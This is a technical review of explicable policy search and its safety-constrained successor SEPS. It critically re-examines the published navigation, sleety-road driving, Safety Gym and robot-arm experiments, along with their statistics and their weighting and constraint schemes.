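| D1 | Explicable policy search | 95.53 (1.88) | 94.87 (1.95) | −0.66 |
| D1 | Task reward only | 97.46 (1.53) | 92.57 (1.48) | −4.89 |
| D1 | Comparisons only | 74.51 (29.92) | 73.01 (28.75) | −1.50 |
| D1 | Policy shaping | 93.91 (3.55) | 89.17 (4.82) | −4.74 |
| D2 | Explicable policy search | 94.07 (2.43) | 92.10 (2.44) | −1.97 |
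| D2 | Task reward only | 95.65 (1.98) | 91.00 (3.15) | −4.65 |
| D2 | Comparisons only | 23.28 (43.71) | 20.94 (43.97) | −2.34 |
| D2 | Policy shaping | 95.55 (3.17) | 90.66 (3.94) | −4.89 |
| D3 | Explicable policy search | 96.80 (1.16) | 94.72 (1.43) | −2.08 |
| D3 | Task reward only | 94.47 (2.77) | 91.88 (3.32) | −2.59 |
| D3 | Comparisons only | −50.76 (56.49) | −50.79 (56.44) | −0.03 |
| D3 | Policy shaping | −178.76 (63.88) | −181.46 (63.87) | −2.70 |
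| D4 | Explicable policy search | 92.37 (1.80) | 92.17 (1.86) | −0.20 |
| D4 | Task reward only | 93.27 (2.03) | 90.77 (2.44) | −2.50 |
| D4 | Comparisons only | 26.52 (49.02) | 26.49 (49.03) | −0.03 |
| D4 | Policy shaping | 90.11 (14.79) | 90.11 (16.63) | 0.00 |

Gong and Zhang write that explicable policy search had the second-highest return in every task, but it came third in D2 and first in D3. No policy can have a higher expected return than the best policy for the task reward, so the agent trained on task reward alone must have fallen at least 2.33 points short of that best policy in D3. This shortfall is larger than the return explicable policy search appears to lose in D1 (1.93), D2 (1.58) or D4 (0.90), so imperfect training could account for much of these differences. Still, explicability evidently reduced return only slightly in these tasks.

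The published explicability scores are harder to interpret because they probably include the return. Subtracting the return leaves zero or less in all 16 cases, as a negative KL divergence requires. In D3, the comparisons-only agent's scores and returns also have nearly the same standard deviation (56.44 and 56.49), as expected if nearly all the variation in the scores came from the return.

If this inference is right, explicable policy search is the most explicable method in D1 and D2, but the comparisons-only agent beats it in D3 and D4, and policy shaping also beats it in D4. The methods would rank the same if the published score were the whole objective, with the KL part multiplied by λ.

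But the differences are not believable as explicability scores either. A value of −0.03 means that the agent behaves almost exactly as the observer expects, which includes reaching the goal. In D3, the comparisons-only agent had an average return of −51, so it must usually have failed. A value of exactly 0 for policy shaping in D4 would mean a perfect match, which is just as unlikely. The sample trajectories are better evidence. In D1 and D2, the agent trained on task reward takes the shortest path, while explicable policy search takes a detour round the pit. Gong and Zhang call this detour new behaviour, since it is neither the best route for the task nor the one the observer expects.

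### Ice or sand

The observer expects the sandy road in both D3 and D4. Explicable policy search takes the icy road in D3 and the sandy road in D4.

Gong and Zhang explain that in D3, an agent that followed the observer's expectation would lose a huge amount of task reward. The policy-shaping agent, which got stuck, lost 273 points of return compared with the agent trained on task reward. Gong and Zhang used λ between 2.0 and 2.8, so the sandy road would have to score about 98 to 137 points higher on explicability to make up for such a loss.

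Under this formula, the agent has a further reason to avoid the sand. The observer expects it to choose the sandy road and to get across, so getting stuck lowers its explicability. Suppose the observer thinks a step on sand has a 5% chance of leaving the agent stuck, when in fact it is certain to. Each such step then adds log 0.05 = −3.00 to the explicability score, and ten of them add −30. D3 is therefore less of a conflict between task and expectation than it looks.

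It is unclear whether the program learned this. Gong and Zhang show one surrogate reward for both D3 and D4, but a surrogate that depends only on state and action should be lower on the sand in D3, where the agent gets stuck, than in D4, where it gets through.

In D4, the agent that took the sandy road earned only 0.90 points less return than the agent trained on task reward. If the differences in the table are roughly right for these two agents, it scored 2.30 points higher on explicability, and any λ above 0.39 would justify the choice.

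### Choosing λ

Gong and Zhang tried values of λ from 0 to 3. In all four tasks, a lower λ made the agent behave more like the one trained on task reward, and a higher λ made it behave more as the observer expected. When the observer had no false beliefs, the agent took the same routes as the one trained on task reward, and perhaps learned them slightly faster, because the surrogate reward gave it useful guidance along the way.

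For the main results, Gong and Zhang set λ by hand for each task, "to show the different behaviors compared to the baselines". The results therefore show that a suitable λ exists, but not that a designer could find it without watching what the agent does. The driving study used λ = 2.0, but its rewards have a different scale, so the agreement with the λ used in the navigation tasks means little. They leave automatic tuning to future work. Hanni and colleagues later replaced the weight with explicit limits.

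### Multiplying two policies

Policy shaping comes closest to doing the same job as explicable policy search. In 2013, Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, had a teacher label an agent's actions "right" or "wrong". If an action has Δ more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, the probability that it is the best action, judged from its own labels, is

C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

where C is the probability that a label is correct. With Δ = 2, this gives 94% for C = 0.8 and 60% for C = 0.55. The agent turns these probabilities into a policy, multiplies it by the policy it has learned from its own reward, and rescales the result so that the probabilities sum to 1.

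Multiplication is the correct way to combine two independent pieces of evidence about which action is best. Griffith and colleagues assume that the teacher knows the best action and that errors occur only in transmission to the agent. Their simulated teacher did know it, and their method had the highest average in six of eight tests against three other ways of using the labels, on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger. In D3 the assumption fails because the observer is wrong about ice and sand. Also, only one of the two policies is about which action is best, while the other is about what the observer expects.

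Gong and Zhang illustrate the failure with two actions. If one policy gives them probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 and the other gives 0.9 and 0.1, the normalized product is 0.5 for each, which gives the agent no basis for choosing between them. They add that this happens "irrespective of the λ used".

That is true only if λ multiplies the probabilities, since a constant factor disappears when they are rescaled to sum to 1. A weight works perfectly well as an exponent. Let p₁ = (0.1, 0.9) be the task policy, let p₂ = (0.9, 0.1) be the policy learned from comparisons, and combine them as p₁ × p₂ʷ:

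| w | First action | Second action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 75% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 90% | 10% |

The original method already has a setting of this kind, because lowering C moves the teacher's policy closer to an even split. In D3, a weight of 0 would have left the agent with the task policy and a return of 94 instead of −179. Gong and Zhang concede in their appendix that a weighting factor "may arguably be used", but maintain that policy shaping is ill-posed when the two policies differ greatly.

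For a single decision, explicable policy search is itself a weighted product. Its solution multiplies π_H by exp(r/λ), and the second factor, once rescaled, is a noisily rational policy for the task. The methods differ when there are many steps. Explicable policy search trains one policy on the combined reward, so it estimates what will happen after entering the sand based on how that same policy will act there. Policy shaping learns each policy as if the agent would follow it alone, and never evaluates the mixture.

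This may explain why policy shaping did worse in D3 than either of the policies it multiplies. If each run had begun with an even choice between ice and sand, many runs would have been good and many terrible. With half the runs returning 94, an average of −179 would require the other half to return about −452, giving a standard deviation of about 273. The actual standard deviation was 64, so almost every run must have failed. One possible cause is that the agent chooses an angle rather than a road. If one policy favours heading right along the ice and the other favours heading down across the sand, the product of their bell curves over the angle peaks between those directions, where the impassable block is. In D4 avoiding the sand helps the task only slightly, so the two policies probably conflict less.

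D3 thus compares a method with a hand-tuned weight to one with no weight. Soft actor-critic trained on r_A + λu_H would have been a more informative baseline, because it would differ from explicable policy search only in lacking the environment entropy, and perhaps in its temperature. Gong and Zhang say they could not give the other agents both kinds of feedback because the formats differ, but u_H is a number per step, like the task reward. Without this baseline, we cannot tell from the navigation tasks whether deriving the objective from a KL divergence produces better behaviour than adding the two rewards.

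## Testing the policy on human observers

A program played the observer in the navigation tasks, so only the driving study can show, at least in principle, whether people find the learned behaviour expected. The 2021 workshop paper, *Explicable Policy Search via Preference-Based Learning under Human Biases*, included a driving study with people, and Gong and Zhang published detailed results in 2022. Hanni and colleagues later took the surrogate reward as given and reported no ratings from people, so the human evidence for the method still comes from the driving study.

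### The sleety road

Gong and Zhang adapted Highway-Env, a simple highway simulator. At each step the car can accelerate, brake, idle, steer left or steer right. It follows another car in the same lane at the same speed until the car in front slows abruptly. The road is covered in sleet, so braking has little effect and changing lanes immediately gives the highest reward.

They chose this scene to bring out *availability bias*, the tendency to overestimate how likely familiar events are. People mostly drive on roads where brakes work, so they may expect brakes to work on sleet too.

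For the training phase, they recruited 15 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and paid each a dollar for 20 minutes. One person failed an attention check. The other 14 did the following:

1. They rated the importance of four aspects of driving from 1 to 5. Distance to the car in front got 4.57 on average, lane following 3.78, average speed 3.42, and speed relative to neighbouring cars 3.28. These ratings became the weights in the task reward.
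2. They watched the car brake on a normal road when the car in front slowed down.
3. They learned that the road was now sleety, saw clips in which braking worked to different degrees, and picked the one that best matched their expectations. Twelve picked a clip in which the car slowed down effectively.
4. They compared pairs of clips, and their answers trained the agents.

Twelve out of 14 is 86%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 60% to 96%, so the false expectation was probably common among similar people. Its cause is less clear, because participants had just watched the brakes work, and some may have relied on that clip instead of their own years of driving. A second group that skipped the clip would have shown how much it affected participants' expectations.

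The first step is unusual because the designer normally writes the task reward in explicable policy search. Here it came from the same people who answered the comparisons. The agent's reward therefore roughly matched what its observers wanted, and the main difference was in what they believed about the brakes. This makes the study a fairly clean test of a false belief about dynamics, but it doesn't test what happens when the designer cares about something the observer has never considered.

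The agent trained only on task reward steered away at once, while the agent trained only on comparisons braked, stayed in its lane and got dangerously close to the car in front. The explicable agent braked before changing lanes, which lowered its return by 0.9 points.

In the main paper, sleet on the road makes the car's dynamics more random, but in the appendix by Gong and Zhang the dynamics are deterministic. If the appendix is right, the true environment entropy is the same everywhere and cannot affect the agent's choice, so the study doesn't test that part of the objective.

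### Eleven raters

Gong and Zhang recruited 15 new people, told them that the road was sleety, and obtained 11 valid responses. The explicable agent received an average rating of 7.6 (standard deviation 2.4), the comparisons-only agent 5.9 (2.2), and the agent trained on task reward alone 5.0 (2.3).

Gong and Zhang analysed the ratings with a one-way ANOVA, a test that compares the differences between group averages with the variation within groups. It gave F(2, 30) = 3.665 and p = 0.037. They also checked that the ratings were close enough to a normal distribution and that the three groups had similar spreads.

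This ANOVA also assumes that the 33 ratings are independent, but 11 people gave three ratings each, and some may have rated all three cars more generously than others did. A repeated-measures ANOVA would have handled this by comparing each person's ratings with one another.

The ANOVA result also doesn't show which policies differ, and Gong and Zhang publish no tests of individual pairs. The p-values from here on are rough calculations from the published averages and standard deviations, not figures from the paper. If the ratings were independent, a t-test would give p ≈ 0.02 for the explicable agent against the agent trained on task reward alone, and p ≈ 0.10 for the explicable agent against the comparisons-only agent. Multiplying by three to correct for the three possible comparisons raises the first value to about 0.05.

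A paired t-test would be more appropriate, but its result depends on how strongly one person's ratings of two cars correlate, which the paper doesn't report:

| Correlation between a person's two ratings | Explicable against task reward only | Explicable against comparisons only |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | p ≈ 0.06 | p ≈ 0.19 |
| 0 | p ≈ 0.03 | p ≈ 0.11 |
| 0.5 | p ≈ 0.004 | p ≈ 0.03 |

If some raters are generous and others severe, the correlation would be positive. It could also be negative, for example if people who like early lane changes dislike braking and vice versa. The published p-value may therefore understate or overstate the evidence, and the 33 individual ratings would show which.

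The advantage over the agent trained on task reward alone is reasonably credible, but the advantage over the comparisons-only agent could easily be due to chance. A study that showed each policy to a separate group would need about 30 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 1.7 points.

### What did they rate?

The explicable agent got the highest rating, 7.6, compared with 5.9 for the comparisons-only agent. The comparisons-only agent is trained only to match what people expect, while the explicable agent gives up some of that for task reward. If the ratings measured expectedness and training were perfect, the comparisons-only agent should have scored at least as high, apart from small differences due to the entropy terms. Either its training went badly, the difference is due to chance, or the raters were judging something besides expectedness.

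The third explanation is likely. Gong and Zhang call the highest-rated agent "the most preferable", and people could easily prefer a car that avoids the vehicle in front. The training questions may have had the same problem, because the appendix refers to preferred behaviour.

The attention check also tested preference, although the study was about expectations. It showed a collision, on the grounds that nobody should prefer one. But a participant who knows how badly brakes work on sleet could expect a collision, so such a check may remove the people with the most accurate beliefs, although it removed only one person in the training phase.

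Gong and Zhang argue that the final ratings support their account of the false belief. Based on the importance ratings, people should have preferred immediate steering on a slippery road. They didn't, so presumably they still thought the brakes would work. This argument is plausible but weak, because different people gave the importance ratings and rated the cars. Also, someone who was sure of the brakes would have had little reason to rate braking followed by steering above braking alone. The raters had seen the braking car almost hit the car in front, which may have lowered its rating.

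There is some evidence that crashes dominate this kind of judgement. In *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*, Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025) describe a pilot study with the same simulator, in which people watched clips of a car and were asked to pick out the same agent among others with different policies. People tended to match clips containing collisions with other clips containing collisions, regardless of the cars' speeds and lane changes.

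### Asking people what will happen next

A more direct test would be to stop the clip before the agent acts and ask observers what it will do. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) provides a usable template. It showed 25 people the first 20 steps of a person's behaviour in a simulated environment and asked them to predict the next five actions. A further study used the same set-up with behaviour that followed a fixed script.

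On the sleety road, one could stop the clip when the car in front slows and ask observers to divide 100% among the five possible actions. Suppose an observer gives braking 70% and steering left 20%. The logarithms of these probabilities, −0.36 and −1.61, are direct estimates of log π_H. One could then show the car braking, stop the clip again, and ask how likely the car is to slow down effectively. If an observer says 90%, the probability of a failed braking attempt is 10%, and log 0.1 = −2.30 is an estimate of log T_H for that outcome.

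For this observer, braking without effect scores −2.66 in total, while steering at once scores −1.61 if the steering works as expected. The unexpected choice to steer is therefore less surprising overall than the expected choice to brake followed by an unexpected result. A single rating from 1 to 10 cannot separate surprise at the choice from surprise at the result. The predictions would also check the surrogate reward, because they don't pass through the comparison model.

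Menkes and colleagues use a similar score to select clips, with a program in place of the observer. They train a classifier on a handful of clips and average the log-probability it gives to the agent's actions in other situations. A high score means that someone who learned from the clips the way the program does could predict the agent well.

An explicable policy should match what people expect before they are taught about the agent, so a test of it needs predictions from people who have seen little of the agent. Two related studies instead examine how well people can learn to understand an agent. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026), participants watch demonstrations that teach, for instance, how large a penalty a robot incurs for crossing mud, and then predict what the robot will do somewhere new. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language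 Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) found that people predicted an agent's actions more accurately after reading their explanations of its behaviour.

Prediction is also an imperfect test of explicability, because an observer who thinks the car is equally likely to pass on the left or the right will guess wrong half the time, although neither choice would surprise them. Chakraborti and colleagues drew this distinction between predictable and explicable plans.

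Ratings cannot safely replace such questions. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) gave people different kinds of explanation of a trained agent and asked them to identify its goal, which they did with an average accuracy of only 34.9%. The kind of explanation with the highest accuracy, 53.0%, also got the best ratings, but the kind with the second-highest accuracy got the worst ratings in every category.

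### Asking how surprised they were

Surprise ratings avoid the problem of the two equally likely lanes because the observer rates the behaviour after seeing it. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) asked 33 people to rate their surprise at a robot's behaviour from 1 to 5 and to say whether they wanted an explanation. Each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting one by 3.30 (95% confidence interval 1.93 to 5.62). If half the people wanted an explanation at one level of surprise, about 77% would want one at a level one point higher.

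So the scale measures something that affects how people deal with a robot. However, this robot acts on explicit beliefs and goals that its designers gave it, rather than on a policy learned from rewards. Nobody has yet shown that explicable policy search lowers surprise on such a scale.

How surprising people find a learned agent's behavior may also depend on how far along they think its training is. *Can you see how I learn?* (2025) studied what people inferred about agents' learning after a plain introduction to reinforcement learning and six videos of agents learning two tasks. A car's swerve may seem ordinary to a viewer who takes it for a beginner's mistake, but it would surprise a passenger who believes the car is ready for the road.

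### Watching whether people follow or take over

Researchers can also observe what people do, for example by measuring *reliance*, meaning whether people go along with the agent. In *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain* (2025), people followed or overrode an automated car's suggestions about avoiding collisions, overtaking and choosing routes, with 0.5, 1.5 or 2.5 seconds to take over. A passenger with half a second may follow a baffling suggestion because there is no time to override it, and a trusting passenger may follow one however much time there is.

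Taking over looks like a better sign that something unexpected has happened, but people may also take over because they expect bad driving. Menkes and colleagues studied takeover choices with a learned driving agent. They combined a well-trained policy for three of the four lanes with a crude one for the leftmost lane, which always took the same action, such as accelerating. Participants watched five episodes and then chose, from each pair of paused scenes, the one where they would take the wheel. Among 160 people, those whose episodes scored high on the classifier's test chose better than those whose episodes scored low (p = 0.02). Those who chose better presumably took over because they expected the car to drive badly in the left lane.

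Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, build this into a model of when people intervene. They assume a person compares the action they would take themselves with what they think the robot is about to do:

P(intervene) = Φ(value of own action − expected value of the robot's action − c)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability, and c is the effort of intervening. Suppose a robot arm is moving quickly towards a jar on the edge of a counter. The person's own action is worth 10, and c is 1. If the jar is glass and the person thinks the robot's action is worth 7, they intervene with probability 0.98. If the jar is plastic and they value the robot's action at 9.5, the probability is 0.31. The person expects the same movement in both cases, so the probabilities differ only because the stakes do.

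Under this model, people would intervene often with an agent whose bad habits they know and rarely with an odd but harmless one, so counting interventions is a poor way to measure expectedness. However, as part of the model, Korkmaz and Bıyık fit a neural network to the person's beliefs about what the robot will do. They train it together with the robot's policy and discard it after training. If kept, the network would provide the estimate of the expected policy that explicable policy search needs, without comparison questions, and researchers could check it against people's own predictions.

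Studies of people supervising robots suggest that the model leaves out other reasons people intervene. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people with remote-control experience supervised a simulated robot arm as it learned three tasks. They tended to step in when progress stalled. Their corrections were better than the robot's own action only 52% to 70% of the time, so a takeover isn't reliable evidence that the robot was doing the wrong thing. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices reacted to obvious signs, such as a robot that had stopped, while experts gave the robot more time to recover and stepped in when they noticed inefficiency or failure. The same policy could therefore appear more or less expected depending on how many of the observers were experts.

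## Replacing the weight with safety and performance limits

An observer who doesn't know about a hazard may expect the agent to go straight through it. In an example from *Safe Explicable Planning*, a robot arm has to hand a box to a person. Spot A is close to the person but next to a cup, and spot B is further away. If the cup is empty, the robot should use A. If it is full, the robot should use B, because at A it might tip the cup over and cause an electric shock. The person hasn't noticed whether the cup is full and expects A either way.

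A weighted sum treats such a hazard as another loss to weigh against expectedness. Suppose that in the two-route example the detour crosses a patch that damages the agent's battery, and the designer counts the damage as a loss of 2. The detour is now worth 7 and the short route 10. The agent crosses the patch in 2% of runs if the reconciliation weight λ is 0.5, in 31% if it is 1, and in 67% if it is 2. A designer who wants at most 5% cannot easily tell which λ will achieve that.

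Nothing guarantees task performance either, because a large enough gain in explicability can make up for an unfinished task. Subtracting a separate safety penalty only adds another weight to tune. Hanni and colleagues point out that Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) tried such a penalty in *Constrained Policy Optimization* and found that the results were highly sensitive to its weight.

The agent needs a limit on lost task reward as well as a safety limit. Hanni and colleagues describe a self-driving car that should save energy, while its passenger expects it to merge onto a highway as fast as possible. If the only limit is a minimum distance to other cars, the car may still accelerate and brake hard to get into a small gap. Adding a limit on lost task reward would push it to wait for a larger gap and change speed gently.

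### A bound when both models are known

*Safe Explicable Planning* looks for the policy with the highest expected return in the observer's model among those that earn at least a fixed fraction of the best possible return in the true model. This bound must hold from every state, so it still applies if something knocks the agent off its usual path.

The observer may prefer one policy from one state and a different policy from another, so the solution is a *Pareto set*. A policy within the bound belongs to this set if no other policy within the bound looks at least as good to the observer in every state and better in at least one. The exact search starts from the agent's best policy and changes one action at a time, with each change lowering the true return, and abandons a branch when it breaks the bound. A greedy search starts from the same policy but accepts only changes that improve it in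 the observer's model and stay within the bound, and it returns a single policy.

Both searches were tested on a 4×5 grid beside a cliff. The agent can safely walk along the edge, but the observer thinks it might slip. Without discounting, walking along the edge returns 94 and the longest detour returns 90, so a bound of about 96% (90/94) would still allow the detour. With a looser bound of 90%, the exact search evaluated about 149,000 policies in 90 minutes and found three in the Pareto set. The greedy search evaluated 19 policies in about a second.

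Even this small grid has 4¹⁶ policies, or about 4 billion. On a larger grid with 301 states, the program had to group similar states into 10 clusters and choose one action for each. The method also needs someone to supply both models, a requirement that explicable policy search was meant to avoid.

The bound treats any policy with a high return as safe, so it can accept dangerous ones. For example, if an agent walking along the edge falls 2% of the time and a fall returns about −100, its average return is 0.98 × 94 − 0.02 × 100 ≈ 90.1, which passes a limit of 90. Setting the bound as a fraction of the best return also fails when that return is negative. If the best possible return is −10, a 90% bound requires at least −9, which no policy can achieve.

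### Expectedness as the objective

Safe Explicable Policy Search (SEPS) keeps safety costs separate from task reward. It looks for the policy that

maximises J(u_H), subject to J(r_A) ≥ d₀ and J(Cᵢ) ≤ dᵢ for every safety cost Cᵢ

where J is the expected discounted sum of a reward or cost under the true dynamics. The designer chooses d₀, the minimum task return, and a maximum dᵢ for each safety cost. In the battery example, a cost of 1 for crossing the patch and a limit of 0.05 would restrict the agent to crossing it in 5% of runs on average.

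Unlike *Safe Explicable Planning*, SEPS does not need a model of the observer, because it uses the surrogate reward u_H instead. The agent can therefore learn by trial and error in the real environment, with continuous states and actions.

Hanni and colleagues also drop the two entropy terms from the explicability score, because they think combining them with u_H would require more weights. Without these terms, the agent looks for the trajectories that the observer finds most probable and no longer tries to follow each trajectory as often as the observer expects.

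In the original two-route example, the short route has a task reward of 10, the detour has a task reward of 9, and the observer expects the detour with probability 0.9. If the agent takes the short route with probability x, its average task reward is 9 + x, so a minimum of d₀ = 9.5 requires x to be at least 0.5. Because u_H is higher for the detour, the agent chooses the smallest allowed x and takes each route half the time.

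| Minimum task return d₀ | Share of short route | Average u_H | −KL score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 or less | 0% | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| 9.1 | 10% | −0.33 | 0 |
| 9.5 | 50% | −1.20 | −0.51 |
| 9.9 | 90% | −2.08 | −1.76 |
| 10 | 100% | −2.30 | −2.30 |

The KL score is best when the agent takes the short route 10% of the time, but SEPS does this only if the limit d₀ happens to be 9.1. If d₀ is 9 or less, the agent always takes the detour.

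A weighted sum without entropy could not reliably produce the even mix. An agent maximising r_A + λu_H would always take the short route for λ below 0.46 and always take the detour for λ above it. At the threshold, every mix would score the same.

SEPS is also unaffected by the scale of u_H. When people's answers are less noisy than the choice formula assumes, the fitted gap in u_H between the routes is too large, and explicable policy search follows the observer's favourite too closely. In SEPS, the detour still scores higher on u_H, and the limit still produces an even mix.

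A drawback of dropping the environment entropy is that the drone from the wind example avoids gusts even when the observer knows about them and expects it to fly through them. When the observer is right about the air, the full score doesn't favour calm air over gusty air. Without the entropy term, the drone loses 0.20 per step in calm air and 0.69 in gusty air.

The constant that comparisons cannot determine also matters more here. If it makes prolonging the task worthwhile, the agent has no reason to stop until its task return falls to d₀.

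### One update of the policy

To solve this problem, Hanni and colleagues use constrained policy optimisation (CPO), the algorithm by Achiam and colleagues. It changes a neural-network policy in small steps and checks the limits at each one. With one safety cost, an update works like this:

1. The agent runs its current policy and records task reward, surrogate reward and safety cost.
2. The program estimates how each of the three expected sums would change if it changed the network's parameters. These gradients are g for the surrogate reward, b₀ for the task reward and b₁ for the safety cost.
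3. It treats the relationships as straight lines and looks for the change in parameters, x, that maximises g·x, subject to J(r_A) + b₀·x ≥ d₀, J(C₁) + b₁·x ≤ d₁ and ½xᵀHx ≤ δ.
4. It adds x to the parameters, and the agent collects new data.

The condition with δ defines the *trust region*. The straight-line estimates are accurate only near the current policy, so the program limits the average KL divergence between the old and new policies' choices. The matrix H describes how fast this divergence grows as the parameters change.

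Each limit either restricts the step or has enough slack to be ignored, which gives four cases:

| Limits that restrict the step | Direction of the step, before H adjusts it |
|---|---|
| Neither | g |
| Task return only | g + ν₀b₀ |
| Safety cost only | g − ν₁b₁ |
| Both | g + ν₀b₀ − ν₁b₁ |

Here ν₀ and ν₁ are positive numbers. The direction is the same as if the agent were maximising u_H + ν₀r_A − ν₁C₁, so the method still uses weights, but the program calculates them from the limits at every update and the designer no longer has to guess them.

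Suppose the task return is 9.7 and d₀ is 9.5, so the task return can fall by at most 0.2. By the straight-line estimates, the best step for u_H would raise the surrogate return by 1 but lower the task return by 0.6, three times the allowed amount. If both gradients have length 1 and H is the identity matrix, CPO takes a step of the same length in a different direction, which raises the surrogate return by 0.90 and lowers the task return by 0.2. The temporary weight on the task reward, ν₀, is 0.44.

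Estimation errors can still make the policy violate a limit. The program then ignores u_H and takes the step that reduces the violation fastest within the trust region. An untrained agent will often earn less than d₀, in which case it first learns the task and later learns to meet the observer's expectations.

If the policy breaks both limits, Hanni and colleagues calculate a recovery step for each and combine them. These steps can cancel out if lowering the safety cost and raising the task return require opposite changes to the policy. Their general formula has the wrong sign for the task limit, where the policy has to move towards a higher return. This is presumably a misprint, because the formula for ordinary updates has the right sign.

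Achiam and colleagues prove that if the program solves each update without the straight-line approximation, the next policy's cost is at most

d + √(2δ) × γ × ε / (1 − γ)²

where ε is the largest amount, over all states, by which the new policy's choices change the expected future cost. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) accordingly describes CPO as bounding the size of the worst violation at each update. The bound can be very loose. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, it allows the cost to exceed the limit by 140. Achiam and colleagues also derive an update that would always respect the limits if the first policy did, but they expect its steps to be too small in practice.

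### Hazards, buttons and a glass

Hanni and colleagues tested SEPS on two simulated tasks from Safety Gym, a collection of environments with built-in hazards. They averaged results over three runs per method in the preprint and eight in a revised version.

In PointGoal, the agent must reach a goal without entering hazardous regions. The user doesn't know these regions are dangerous, but expects the agent to avoid some boxes they think are fragile. The agent trained only on task reward took the shortest path and pushed a box aside. The agents trained on u_H alone, or on r_A + 2u_H, avoided the boxes but drove through the hazards. SEPS avoided both the boxes and the hazards, and was the only method that respected the safety limit.

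This result was almost certain in advance, because none of the other agents received any safety cost in training. It confirms that an agent needs information about a hazard to avoid it, but not that a limit works better than a penalty. Hanni and colleagues call the weighted agent EPS, although it lacks the entropy terms of explicable policy search.

They also report that SEPS did better than all three agents on both task reward and u_H. The limits can't explain this, since no policy can have a higher expected u_H return than the best policy for u_H alone. The other agents must have fallen short of their own best policies. This may be partly because they were trained with a different algorithm, PPO.

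PointButton is a fairer test. The agent has to reach a goal without hitting moving obstacles called gremlins, and can press two buttons on the way for extra reward. It loses reward when it moves away from the goal. The user expects it to press both buttons first and doesn't mind the extra distance. All three methods used CPO and the same kind of safety limit:

| Method | How it treats the task reward | What the agent did |
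|---|---|---|
| SEPS | Minimum return d₀ = 0 | Pressed the closer button, then reached the goal |
| SEPS without the task limit | Ignores it | Pressed both buttons, then reached the goal |
| Weighted sum | Adds it to the objective, with λ = 3 | Pressed the closer button but wandered on the way |

The safety limit for SEPS was d₁ = 2.5. All three agents avoided the gremlins, but both alternatives earned less task reward than SEPS. The experiment shows that the task limit has an effect and that one particular weight did badly. A different weight might have done as well as SEPS, but finding it would take the trial and error that the limit is supposed to avoid.

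Hanni and colleagues consider d₀ easier to set than λ because it has a clear meaning. This is true if the designer knows what returns mean in the task. In PointButton, an agent that never moves gets no reward or penalty, so its return is 0 and it satisfies d₀ = 0. The limit therefore didn't guarantee that the agent would reach the goal. The agent went there because u_H also rewards the buttons and the goal.

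The researchers also had a UR5 robot arm help set a table. The user expects it to put a cup near them, but reaching there can tip over a glass, which the researchers replaced with an empty plastic bottle. The agent trained on task reward put the cup beside the glass, away from the user, and the agent trained on u_H knocked the glass over. The weighted agent lifted the glass out of the way before placing the cup near the user, while SEPS gently pushed the glass aside, which took fewer movements. This was a single scene with preset object positions, so it shows that the method can run on a robot but is little evidence of its reliability.

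In all these experiments, Hanni and colleagues assumed a surrogate reward that already captured the user's expectations instead of learning one from people's answers, so "expected" here means expected according to a function they supplied. They leave a user study to future work. If u_H were fitted to real answers, the limits should prevent some of the damage from errors in it, since the agent cannot give up more task return or safety than the limits allow. Within those limits, however, the agent would still follow u_H even where it was wrong.

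### Safe on average

The limits apply to averages over many runs. With d₁ = 2.5, an agent could meet the limit with no collisions in nine runs out of ten and a cost of 25 in the tenth. Discounting also makes later collisions count less, so with γ = 0.99, a collision 100 steps into a run counts only about a third as much as one at the start.

Hanni and colleagues suggest two remedies. One is *shielding*, in which a separate program blocks unsafe actions before the agent takes them. The other is to limit a measure of risk instead of the average cost. *TRC* (2023), a trust-region method like CPO, uses conditional value at risk, the average cost over the worst runs, which make up a chosen share of all runs. If that share were 10%, the agent with one terrible run in ten would have a value of 25 and fail a limit of 2.5.

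The limits can also conflict if every safe route to the goal returns less than d₀. No policy then satisfies both, and someone has to lower d₀ without knowing by how much. *Safe Explicable Planning* avoids this when returns are positive, because its bound is a fraction of the best return and the best policy always meets that bound. SEPS could set d₀ the same way, but it would first need to learn the best safe return.

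Many robots will need more than one safety limit. The CPO update allows any number, but Hanni and colleagues worked out its solution only for two limits in total, including the one on task return. Three limits would give 8 cases to solve, and ten would give 1,024. They tried a general-purpose solver instead, but it was too slow to be practical. Solving the problem in its equivalent *dual* form may be faster, because the dual has only one unknown per limit and one for the trust region, however many parameters the network has. Ten limits would give 11 unknowns.

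## How many comparisons are needed

Gong and Zhang don't state how many comparisons they used in either experiment. Their program stops collecting comparisons after a set number of pairs, which they don't specify. Hanni and colleagues supplied the surrogate reward themselves in their safety experiments, so they used no comparisons.

The 14 valid participants in the driving study had about 20 minutes each, including time for instructions and importance ratings. At ten seconds per answer, they could have given at most about 1,680 answers in total. The real number was probably much smaller, because the researchers picked the pairs by hand, according to the appendix. Any better estimate has to come from statistics and related methods.

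### What one answer is worth

An answer to a question with two options carries at most one bit of information, and it carries a full bit only if both options were equally likely beforehand. If the program could already predict the answer with 90% confidence, the answer carries 0.47 bits. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways to order 20 clips from least to most expected, and the base-2 logarithm of that number is 61.1, so finding the right order takes at least 62 answers, even from an observer who never makes a mistake.

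Real observers are inconsistent, which raises the number. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an observer really tends to pick one segment of a pair or is choosing at random. With a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the tendency, the number of answers to that one question is roughly:

| True tendency to pick the first segment | Answers needed |
|---|---|
| 60% | 194 |
| 75% | 29 |
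| 90% | 10 |

Nobody would compare the same pair 194 times, and a person who remembered the pair would not give independent answers. Asking 194 different people measures how many prefer each option, not how sure one person is.

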